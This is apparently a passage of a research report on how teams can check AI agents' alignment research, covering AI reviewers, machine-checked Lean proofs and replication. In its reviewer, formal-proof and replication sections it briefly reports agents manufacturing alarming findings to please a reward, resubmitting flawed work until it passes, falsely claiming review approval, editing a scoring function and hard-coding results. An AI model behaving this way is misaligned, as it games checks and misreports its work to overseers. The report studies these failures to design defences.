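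Nine of the 100 errors got past all nine general-purpose systems on Litvak's leaderboard. If the systems had missed errors independently, each error would have had only about a one in 2,000 chance of doing so. Like Kohli's nine judges, these systems were far from independent, but a team can still gain by choosing reviewers from different model families.

Combining reviewers also creates more to read. The nine systems made 3,211 comments on ten papers, or about 320 per paper, including duplicates. Litvak didn't measure how many were wrong. Another model could help sort the comments. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, three leading models agreed with experts' assessments of review comments about as often as the experts agreed with one another.

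People and AI reviewers may complement each other better than AI reviewers complement one another. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that people and AI reviewers flagged largely different paragraphs. That is encouraging, but both could still miss the same flaw while commenting on different parts of a paper.

### When agents learn what the reviewer wants

Agents trained to satisfy an AI reviewer may learn to produce whatever the reviewer approves. Rosu and Wang (2026) saw this happen in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for bad behaviour. They first rewarded it according to how concerning the results seemed. They also tried a simple right-or-wrong reward on models with a known hidden behaviour. Under these rewards, the agent learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions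 it had not established.

Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model instead of scoring one alone, and when half of the training cases contained no hidden behaviour. The trained agent then scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, where the larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0. Its score for how realistic its tests looked rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above Opus 4.6's. The researchers could make these changes because they knew which models had a hidden behaviour. A team training agents on open research questions wouldn't know the answers, so it would have to mix in problems that people have already solved.

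Even without such training, an agent can get flawed work past a reviewer by resubmitting it until it passes. One defence is to use a final reviewer from a different model family whose comments the agents never see. The reviewer should also send its verdict directly to the team, because Zhang found that some coding agents falsely claimed approval from review agents.

### Asking for evidence that people can run

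AI reviewers are more useful when they can test a claim instead of just reading it. Zubeldia and colleagues gave the same detailed instructions to Claude Opus 4.7 alone and to the same model in Claude Code, where it could run programs and retrieve papers. With these tools, the model detected 91.1% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers, up from 79.1%, and 71.4% of the mathematical errors, up from 55.0%.

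Giving an AI reviewer access to the cited papers may not be enough, because it may not use that access. Claude Code could download them but caught only 26.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics. Skepthical, the team's own reviewer, has to retrieve them and caught 46.7%. Skepthical had no such lead in machine learning, where the models seemed to have learned the literature already.

A team could also require each objection to come with a runnable counterexample. If an AI reviewer says that a function fails on empty input, it should supply a short test that shows the failure. If it says that a formula is wrong, it should give values for which the two sides differ. A person can run the counterexample in a minute and ignore the objection if the claimed error doesn't appear. This should help most with mathematics, where Zubeldia and colleagues found the most false alarms. Their benchmark already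 checks numerical objections by turning them into short programs. Nobody has measured how much reviewing time the requirement would save.

The rule would be harmful if the team applied it to everything. No short program can show that an honesty test reveals little about a model in real use, so a reviewer that had to supply one might drop its most important objection.

### Choosing what people read

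Suppose the team has 60 reading hours a week for its 200 outputs, half of which are sound. Two people in turn spend an hour on each promising output, with the same error rates as the readers in the earlier example. The team can choose which outputs to read at random, or first screen them with an AI reviewer that passes 70% of sound outputs and 22% of flawed ones, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with logs and code.

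| How the team chooses what to read | Sound outputs accepted | Flawed outputs accepted | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 15 | 2 | 10% |
| AI filter, with misses unrelated to the readers' | 21 | 1 | 3% |
| AI filter that misses every flaw both readers miss | 20 | 3 | 14% |

In either case, the filter increases the sound work the team gets from the same reading time by at least a third. Whether it also makes the accepted work more reliable depends on which flaws it misses. The filter rejects 30 of the 100 sound outputs, but this matters little because the team would have left about 160 outputs unread anyway. When an output is important or expensive to produce, a person should look at the objection before discarding it.

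The evidence also supports using AI reviewers to rank work, at least when the problem is visible in the records. METR's best monitor gave a cheating run a higher suspicion score than a clean one 96% of the time. A team can check the highest-scoring work first and stop when its time runs out, without treating the scores as probabilities. It can also combine AI reviewers with the random audits described earlier to estimate how often agents make errors.

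Final acceptance requires much more. The 99% detection rate in Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's test covers only single errors from a catalogue. If it applied to all flaws in agents' work, a reviewer that passed most sound outputs could easily meet a 95% standard. In Litvak's test, however, no system caught seven of the 100 errors. If the same share of flawed outputs went undetected and half of all outputs were sound, at most 93.5% of accepted outputs would be sound. Before using an output as evidence that a model is safe to release, a person would still have to look for the kinds of flaw that no AI reviewer had reported.

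## Can machine-checked proof replace reading?

Human and AI reviewers can miss flaws in a mathematical argument. A stricter check is to have the agent write the argument in a formal language, so that a small program can test every step and reject the proof if any step fails. Even if the agent is careless and the proof runs to millions of lines, a person needs to read only the claim and the definitions it uses. In 2026, AI agents produced proofs this way that no team of reviewers could have read. How much this can help alignment research depends on which of the field's claims people can write in a formal language.

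### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software for writing and checking mathematics in a formal language. Many recent AI projects use one called Lean. Someone first writes the claim as a formal statement, and then a person or an agent writes a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from definitions, earlier theorems and axioms (statements that Lean accepts without proof), so nobody has to trust the proof's writer.

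LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* gives a one-line example:

`theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl`

The statement is 1 + 1 = 2, and the proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which means both sides have the same value. The kernel works out 1 + 1, gets 2, and accepts the proof.

Suppose an agent has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice some whole number, so the agent can write the two numbers as 2k and 2m. It then has to find a whole number n such that 2k + 2m = 2n. The kernel checks its answer without considering the agent's past record. If the agent gives n = km, the kernel rejects the proof because the equation does not hold in general. If it gives n = k + m, the kernel accepts the proof because the equation follows from the rules of arithmetic.

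The kernel's false pass rate f is zero, so by the earlier formula, 100% of the outputs it accepts are sound, whatever the base rate. Suppose only one in 100 of an agent's attempts at a theorem is a valid proof. After 500 independent attempts, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one is valid, and the kernel will accept it. The human reader from the earlier example would pass an attempt much sooner, but the attempt they passed would have a 97% chance of being wrong. Resubmitting work until it passes undermines other kinds of review, but with a kernel it only uses computer time.

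The axioms behind a proof also need checking. Lean's official guide explains that the tick marks beside a finished theorem appear even if an earlier theorem it relies on has a gap. A one-line command reveals such gaps by listing every axiom behind the theorem, and an ordinary proof should need only Lean's three standard ones. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes a nonsensical proof of a few lines that got the tick marks because two parts of Lean split the same piece of text differently. The command's list for this proof included a fourth axiom, which amounted to trusting Lean's compiler.

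The kernel can also have bugs. Lean's developers (2026) fixed one in July 2026. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which describes an alternative checker, calls such bugs rare but recommends also checking proofs with independently written programs.

For AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed, the guide recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the statement in a separate file, and the tool checks that the agent proved exactly that statement. This also protects against an honest agent that drifts towards an easier problem, as one of Trehan and Chopra's coding agents did.

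### Proofs too long to read

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. It has a long history of wrong proofs. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, a prize announced in 1908 attracted 621 incorrect attempts in its first year. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, but two months into the checking a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles needed about a year to fix it.

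In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a version of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days. The Lean version has 13 million lines, over five times as many as Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

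The agents made many mistakes. In early attempts they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which. On the third day, one agent was planning a step around a false claim about the coefficients of certain functions until another agent pointed out the error. The agents also usually checked that a statement was true before trying to prove it, which caught several false statements early. These checks saved time, but the final result does not depend on them, because the kernel would not have accepted a proof of a false statement.

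Human review could not have given the same confidence. The finished proof uses 29,511 intermediate theorems. If reviewers were 99.99% sure of each one and their errors were independent, the chance that all were right would be about 5%. The machine check needed a lot of memory. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had started a multi-year project to formalise the theorem, ran out on his own machine and had to borrow one with 96 processor cores.

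Two months later, the company Axiom Math released an even longer proof, this one of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

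The work exposed errors in the published proof, mostly small ones such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. Axiom also had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, says that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, explain that their version avoids the problem by a different route.

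Bowkis and colleagues fear that a whole field can accept flawed work. Here, experts had relied on a faulty argument in one of the best-known proofs in mathematics. The main conclusion still held, but putting the proof into a formal language exposed the faulty step.

Formal proof has also become practical for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to check for crashes. Claude turned these tests into formal statements about every input up to a fixed size, then proved that none of those inputs would crash the program.

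The proofs are written in Rocq, another proof assistant, and are about 180 million lines long, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). While writing them, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. Some of these bugs let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

The guarantee is narrower than "123 secure libraries" suggests. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 ways of calling the libraries, with inputs under 64 MB, in a mathematical model of a particular kind of chip and operating system. A library that returns wrong answers without crashing would still meet the guarantee.

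### Right answers to the wrong question

Feng and colleagues' study of the Erdős problems shows how much checking people have to do without a proof-checking kernel, and what a kernel would miss. Their agent, Aletheia, wrote its solutions in ordinary mathematical language, so mathematicians had to grade every solution that passed the AI screening.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open that the agent attempted | 700 |
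| Candidate solutions after the AI screening | 212 |
| Candidates that people could definitely grade | 200 |
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct under some reading of the problem | 63 |
| Correct under the intended reading | 13 |

Even the last figure overstates how much new mathematics the agent produced. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work in formal mathematics, notes that five of the 13 solutions seemed to be new. For the other eight, the agent had found an already published solution.

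If the agent had written its solutions in Lean, the kernel would have rejected the 137 wrong ones and saved the mathematicians most of their grading. But 50 of the other 63 solutions correctly answered a question that wasn't the intended one. If the formal statements had allowed the same unintended readings, all 63 proofs would have passed, though only 21% answered the intended question. If someone had first written each intended question in Lean, the kernel would have rejected those 50 as well. The benefit of perfect proof checking therefore depends heavily on who writes the formal statements and how carefully.

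The study dates from January 2026, and models have advanced a lot since then. That same month, GPT-5.2 Pro proved several Erdős problems, and another AI system translated the proofs into Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes these problems as generally considered easy to solve, and one turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Epoch AI now has a benchmark of 68 conjectures drawn from the open Erdős problems that seemed hardest and most interesting. The benchmark states each conjecture in Lean in advance, so an agent can't succeed by choosing an easier interpretation.

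### When the statement is wrong

Buzzard gives an example of a misformalised statement in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog. The statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

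This mistake would soon become apparent, because no agent could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3. No number meets both conditions, so the statement covers no cases and can't be false. An agent could prove it in a few lines, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

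Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove will be over-represented among finished proofs. Suppose agents receive 1,000 formal statements, of which 100 are accidentally too easy. If they prove 20% of the faithful statements and 60% of the easy ones, they deliver 180 proofs of the intended claims and 60 proofs of something else. A quarter of the accepted proofs support the wrong claim, although only a tenth of the statements were wrong. Better agents would reduce this share by proving more of the faithful statements, but it would still be 10% if they proved everything.

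Reading the statement is quick only when it uses familiar definitions. The formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line, and comparator confirmed that it matches Mathlib's. Buzzard reports that a recent attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. Axiom's statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines. At two lines a minute, reading all 43.1 million lines would take a person about 180 working years. Reading only the 5,600 would take 47 hours, which is still a long review. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups in the list.

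Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that the agents managed to prove it. This reasoning works for many errors. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false. But a definition that was too broad would add things to the list that do not belong there, and the claim that every finite simple group is on the list could still be true.

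A simpler problem is that Lean code published with a paper may not prove the paper's main result. Among 290 OpenAI theorems that came with code, Buzzard found about 38 where the code did not even state the main theorem. For one paper that claimed to settle a question open since 1960, the code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it did. On the other hand, three papers without Lean code had to be retracted because of a sign error, which is the kind of mistake a kernel catches.

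A proof may also depend on assumptions that nobody has checked. An author can add a hard earlier result as an axiom instead of proving it, and the kernel will accept whatever follows from it. On the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) estimated that every extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. In proofs about software, the assumptions are often in the model of the machine. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions.

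*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* offers a bet that within a year, someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator but takes experienced Lean users at least 48 hours to recognise as flawed. The flaw could be a subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean. The paper presents this as a risk to AI safety because people may one day rely on such proofs to decide whether to trust a system.

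A team can test a statement much as it would test code. Someone who hasn't seen the original claim can translate the formal version back into English. Agents can search for an example that satisfies all the assumptions, which would expose the contradictory condition on n, and try to prove simple facts that should follow from the definitions. They can also try to prove the opposite of the statement, which would have exposed the problem with 0 immediately. These tests don't guarantee that the statement is right, but a mistake would have to go undetected by all of them, and people can use the time they would have spent reading the proof to check the statement.

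Testing a theorem's statement cannot show that the result matters, so someone who knows the subject still has to judge that. Many of the unintended answers in the Erdős study were trivial, and they would have been just as trivial with a formal proof.

### How far proof reaches in alignment

The essay *Asking the Right Question* (2026) presents formal methods as a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI work that people could not check unaided. A person confirms that the formal statement expresses the intended claim, and the proof assistant's kernel checks the proof. Alignment researchers could then have much less to read wherever the claim has a precise definition.

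Code is the most promising place to start. Earlier, an agent edited a scoring function so that every submission would pass. A team could prove that a submitted program cannot change the scorer, or that no test question appears in the training data. It could also prove that the software around an agent blocks certain actions unless a person approves them. Such a proof applies to every future run, so the team would not have to read each log for that kind of cheating. It might still have to look for other kinds, because agents that can't edit the score could exploit a pattern in the data instead.

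Some of this work is already happening on software that runs agents. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal version of the company's toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs, including some that depended on the timing of events. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs but point out that it does not show that the toolkit is correct. Showing that would require someone to define correct behaviour and show that the formal version matches the real code.

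Researchers can also prove theorems about methods of oversight. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, using complexity theory to argue that a judge with limited time could settle much harder questions by listening to two ideal debaters than by working alone. Irving has since written a Lean proof that a later, more efficient version of debate works under its stated assumptions. Lean's kernel can confirm that the conclusion follows from those assumptions, but the theorem replaces the human judge with an idealised one. Carro and colleagues got uncertain results with real judges, but these do not contradict the theorem because the people and models in the experiment did not meet its assumptions.

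Theorems about idealised agents have the same limit. For example, if an agent is unsure what its user wants, and the user always makes the right choice about whether to switch it off, the agent provably gains nothing by disabling the switch. A developer who wanted to rely on this result would still need experiments and judgement to decide whether a trained model behaves like the agent in the theorem and whether its users choose well.

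Proving anything about a trained model itself is harder. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who both worked on the proofs for the 123 libraries, had earlier joined other researchers in proving minimum accuracies for tiny language-model-style networks that pick the largest of several numbers, a task with an exact right answer. A large model might have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of just 100 tokens. No proof could check these one at a time, so it would have to use some structure in the model's internal calculations that covers all of them. Researchers only partly understand that structure.

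A more basic obstacle to proving honesty is that nobody has a formal statement to prove. A model's calculations are precise, so a researcher can state exactly which token it will produce for a given prompt. But an honest model does not try to make others believe things it thinks are false, and there is no agreed way to define a model's beliefs or intentions in terms of its calculations. Even labelling single examples of deception is difficult, as Smith and colleagues argued, and a definition that covered every possible conversation would be harder to write.

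A team could choose a substitute that it can define, such as a probe's score staying below a certain level on every prompt. Even if an agent proved this, the result would be only as good as the probe, and von Klinski and colleagues found weaknesses in every published probe they tested. The proof could be correct even if the model lied, and people might trust it more than an experiment because of its formal guarantee.

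Formal proof also cannot fix the problem of shared assumptions in an overall safety assessment. Agents could formalise every derivation in the ten papers from the earlier example and remove all doubt about the reasoning, but the odds in favour of safety would stay at about 5 to 1. Writing the argument formally might still help, because the shared assumption would have to appear in the statement or the axioms, where a reviewer could find it.

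For the probe report discussed earlier, proof can therefore take over only a small part of the review. The agent could prove that its code calculates the reported score correctly and that no response appears in both the training and test data. The reviewer could then skip those parts of the code and spend the time on the conditions that need judgement, such as whether the labels are right.

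## What does replication show?

Most claims in alignment research are about what happened in an experiment, so no proof can settle them. But a team can repeat the experiment, and agents have made that much faster. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, asked people to reproduce results from 20 published papers, with or without an agent's help. People with an agent finished in about half the time, and a fifth of the attempts without one hit the three-hour limit. This makes Leike's suggestion that agents replicate interesting findings many times practical. How much the replications establish depends on what changes between attempts, because an error in any part that stays the same will recur.

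### Six ways to repeat an experiment

Suppose an agent reports that a new training method makes a model 20 percentage points less likely to drop a correct answer when a user objects. A team could repeat the work in six ways, listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

| What the team does | Errors this can catch | Errors this repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the agent's code | Numbers that the code never produced, missing files | Every bug and every poor choice in the code |
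| Trains again with new random seeds | A lucky training run | Bugs, test questions that leaked into training |
| Has a separate agent rebuild the method from its written description | Bugs, steps missing from the report | Flaws in the method or the test questions |
| Tests on new data | Quirks of the original questions | Quirks that the new questions share, a poor measure |
| Tries a larger or different model | Effects peculiar to one model | A poor measure |
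| Uses a different research design | A poor measure | Assumptions behind both designs |

The order is only rough, because a stronger form of replication doesn't always include the weaker ones. If the team tests on new questions but keeps the original code, a bug in the scoring will distort the new result too. Rebuilding the code and reusing the original questions would probably avoid the bug, but would repeat any quirk in those questions.

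Rerunning an experiment with new seeds can show whether a result was luck, but it catches few other errors. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. If an agent reported the best of 20 models that differed only in their seeds, the mean of five fresh runs would usually show that its score was partly luck. The fresh runs would not reveal a leaked test question, because the leak would help every run equally.

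Repeating an experiment on new data and new models tests whether the result carries over. In Anthropic's studies, some methods that exploited a pattern in the data still passed when tested on new problems with the same pattern. One method that worked on small models made no clear difference in production.

A replication would expose a poor measure only if it used a different design. The agent's test counts how often the model drops a correct answer under pressure, and a method could lower that count by making the model stubborn. Repeating the test with more questions of the same kind, or on a larger model, would show the same misleading improvement. A different design would also have users object to wrong answers, to check whether the model still changes its answer when it should.

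### Rerunning the code

Agents are now very good at rerunning other people's code. CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper and asks questions about the results. The best agents scored around 20% when the benchmark was new. In December 2025, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78%, which rose to 95% after the developers corrected their grading errors. Nadgir and colleagues then built a revised version with 39 tasks, and the best agent solved them all.

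The benchmark was revised because the agents' logs showed that 15 tasks were faulty and 20 had shortcuts. In some tasks, an agent could read the answer from an existing file without running the analysis. The same could happen when a team asks one agent to rerun another's work, so the team should delete the old results first.

The team should also ignore the agent's reported confidence. Five agents in the study succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32.1%, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

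When a rerun fails, the claim may still be true. Alizadeh and colleagues list causes of failure unrelated to the finding, including undocumented dependencies, mismatched software versions and operating system differences. The agent's scaffold also matters. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the revised tasks in one scaffold and 51.3% in another.

CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code the developers knew to work, so high scores show that agents can reproduce results that are reproducible. A team also needs agents that notice when a result does not hold. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) describes ReplicatorBench, which includes social-science findings that failed to replicate. Agents must write down a plan before they run the analysis, which makes it harder to adjust the method until the answer looks right.

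### Rebuilding from the description

An agent that never sees the original code is unlikely to copy its bugs. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, tested this on 48 social-science papers whose results people had already reproduced. A language model extracted the method from each paper, and an agent wrote new code from that description and the data. The researchers hid the papers' results from the agent because agents in early trials had often copied them. They call any repeat on the original data "reproduction" and use "replication" only for new data.

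For the three best agents, the new estimates had the same sign as the originals more than 85% of the time and fell within the original 95% confidence interval more than 70% of the time. A matching sign is weak evidence because a random estimate would match half the time. At 85%, a match multiplies the odds that the original is sound by only 1.7. The interval is a stricter test, but rejecting every estimate outside it would discard up to 30% of the good ones.

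Kohler and colleagues traced most of the mismatches to papers that had not fully described their methods, and fewer to mistakes by the agents. When a team finds a mismatch, it should therefore check the description before rejecting the claim. It can prevent many such mismatches in its own agents' work by accepting only reports that a second agent can follow.

Matching a published result can also mislead. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) reports that 11 of 13 astronomy papers from *Nature* left at least one step ambiguous enough to allow more than one analysis. It also looked more closely at another result, a published distance scale of about 2.70 kiloparsecs. Twelve workable analyses gave values from 2.16 to 3.53, and one recovered the published figure. An agent that knew the figure could try analyses until one matched. Its report would look like a successful replication,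 but the work would mainly show that the result depends on unstated choices.

Agents have more trouble rebuilding a paper's work than rerunning it. OpenAI's PaperBench asks them to rebuild machine-learning papers from scratch. In the first tests, in 2025, the best agent averaged 21.0% and did not outperform people with machine-learning PhDs. LLM Stats' *PaperBench* page, which collects scores, now lists only one model, Kimi K2.5, at 63.5%. The two scores may not be comparable, because one version of the test grades the code without running it.

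*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) created 310 tasks by removing one results figure at a time from 100 papers, and gave agents up to an hour for each. An AI judge scored the attempts on five criteria, including whether the agent's figure looked like the original, whether the experiment tested what the paper described, and whether the agent had cheated.

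Falck and colleagues trained a small model, Faraday, to direct a coding agent that runs on GPT-5.5. On papers from fields outside its training, Faraday scored 8% higher than GPT-5.5 alone and 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8. They report that Faraday was more likely to build the mechanism behind a claim than the larger models, which sometimes hard-coded the output instead. A hard-coded figure can match the original perfectly, but the match is no evidence that the original result is correct.

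### Errors that only specialists noticed

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) divides 20 astrophysics papers into 111 tasks, most of them written by one of the paper's authors. The best model at the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 22%. Counting only its best attempt at each paper raised this to 39%, so repeated attempts did produce more correct answers. But the graders could pick out the best attempt because they had the published values. A team with a new finding has no published values to check against, and may not be able to tell which of several answers is right.

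Christine Ye, who managed the project, describes the difficulty in *candid thoughts on ReplicationBench* (2025). Ye could often catch the obvious failures by reading the agents' reasoning and code comments, because the agents usually said when they had skipped a step or used a fallback. One reported an estimate made "via visual inspection" instead of the required fit.

Specialists found errors that Ye had no way to notice. One agent was fitting emission lines, the bright peaks in a spectrum that show what a galaxy's gas is made of. It chose a range of wavelengths that left out some of the lines, so its measure of how well the fit worked meant little in that case. It also passed a spectrum to a standard software library without the resampling that the library requires. Ye writes that plenty of errors "fly completely over my head", and worries about a future in which many outputs look passable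 even to people with a degree in the field.

Rerunning that agent's code would have reproduced both mistakes exactly. Another agent rebuilding the work from scratch would have caught them only if it knew the library better or chose a different range. Ye also notes that an early error can spoil every later step, which partly explains why the best attempts did so much better than the average. A team could therefore compare replications step by step and focus on the first step where they differ.

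### The same mistake in run after run

Brown and colleagues (*Fish and Fisheries*, 2026) measured what repeated runs have in common in fisheries and ecological modelling. One of the researchers describes the study in Seascapemodels' *AI agents can create convincing ecological models* (2026). Four AI models each did three tasks ten times, following specifications several pages long. The tasks were to relate fish numbers to coral habitat, fit a growth curve, and calculate how much catch a fishery yields for each young fish that enters it.

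The agents' accuracy varied a lot between runs, from getting every parameter right to making systematic errors in part of the analysis. The researchers recommend comparing runs, which would expose such errors.

Other mistakes recurred. In the yield task, both Claude models repeatedly applied natural deaths to the youngest age class, although the instructions told them not to, and this changed the catch estimates. In the habitat task, the predictors were strongly collinear, meaning so closely related that a statistical model can't separate their effects, and none of the agents checked for this. The researchers had left this standard check out of the specification to see whether any agent would think of it. A team that ran four models ten times each could have had 40 analyses of the same data without any warning of the collinearity.

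The models in this study are old, and a current one might well run the check. The pattern probably matters more than the particular mistake. Repetition reveals errors that vary from run to run, but when every run makes the same error, the matching results look like agreement.

Runs can also disagree without any of them being wrong. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock-market data and the same six hypotheses. The agents got substantially different results because they chose different ways to measure the same thing, as human researchers do. If an alignment claim holds under some reasonable measures and fails under others, the team should report the whole range, because an average would hide the fact that the claim depends on the measure.

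### What five agreeing agents are worth

The usual remedy for shared mistakes is to use different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using more accurate models may therefore make the agents' remaining errors harder to catch by comparing their answers.

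A standard formula converts this kind of overlap into a number of independent opinions. If n agents have errors with an average correlation ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With no correlation, five agents count as five. With a correlation of 1, they count as one.

Researchers have measured ρ in several settings. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested AI judges on labels for products in online shops and found 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates and found 0.59. Kohli's nine judges averaged 0.39.

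| Whose errors | Correlation | Independent opinions in a group of five |
|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters | 0.1 to 0.3 | 2.3 to 3.6 |
| AI judges from different families | 0.34 | 2.1 |
| Kohli's nine AI judges | 0.39 | 2.0 |
| AI judges from one family | 0.53 | 1.6 |
| Small models making estimates | 0.59 | 1.5 |
| Three leading models' forecasts | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Adding agents soon stops helping, because the effective number of independent answers can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.59, 30 answers from different models count as only 1.65 independent answers.

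Suppose each of five agents always confirms a sound result and wrongly confirms a flawed one 30% of the time. One confirmation multiplies the odds that the result is sound by 1/0.3, or 3.3. Five independent confirmations would multiply them by 1/0.3⁵, or about 412. Now suppose that 25% of flawed results contain a flaw that all five agents miss, and that the agents rarely miss anything else. Each agent still wrongly confirms 30% of flawed results, but all five now wrongly confirm about 25% of them, so five confirmations multiply the odds by only 4. In this example, the correlation between any two agents' misses is 0.78, close to the figure for the forecasts. As with the ten papers that shared an assumption, more confirmations of the same kind would add almost nothing.

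Kohli's data show the same effect in practice. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the judges' errors coincide because hard questions mislead all of them, but Kohli estimates that difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's overall shortfall in accuracy.

The evidence is mixed on how much using agents from different families helps. It helped in *SynthAVE*. In the estimation study, models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. Hossain and colleagues found that neither a different family nor a different style of prompt removed the shared errors. Two of their judges that differed only in their training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Mixing families takes little effort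 and is probably worth doing, but a team shouldn't treat each family's results as independent evidence.

These correlations may overstate the problem for replication. A judge or forecaster answers from what it has learned, while an agent that reruns an experiment gets a measurement that can contradict its expectations. Errors in the measured number may therefore be nearly independent even when errors in the design or interpretation are not. The fisheries study is consistent with this, but nobody seems to have measured the correlation directly for agents that replicate research.

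### What a failed replication shows

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, published its attempt to repeat 100 psychology studies, 97 of which had reported a statistically significant effect. If all 97 effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 of the replications should have been significant. Only 35 were, and the effects in the replications were on average about half as large as in the originals.

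This was strong evidence that the published findings as a group were too optimistic, but it did not show which of the other 62 were false. Some replications differed from the originals in ways that might have mattered. In 2016, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues objected that one study, in which Stanford students watched other Stanford students discuss admissions, had been repeated with students in Amsterdam.

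A replication can also be too small to detect a real effect that the original study exaggerated. The replications had on average a 92% chance of detecting an effect of the reported size. If a finding had a 50% chance of being true, a failed replication would lower that chance to about 8%. But if the true effect is half the reported size, the same replication would detect it only about 39% of the time, and a failure would lower the chance to about 38%.

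Replications of agents' findings also need to allow for a smaller effect than the one reported, because the best score out of many attempts is usually too high. A team that expects the true effect to be half the reported one needs about four times as many test questions or training runs to have the same chance of detecting it. With fewer, it will discard methods that work but less well than the agent reported.

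The collaboration interpreted its successes just as carefully. A successful replication shows that a result is reliable, but any alternative explanation for the original result could also explain the repeat. The stubborn model, for example, would pass every replication that used the same measure.

### Choosing a replication by the claim's use

A reasonable rule is that the replication should change whatever will be different when the team uses the claim. If the team wants to apply a training method to a larger model, ten more runs on the small model are a poor use of the budget.

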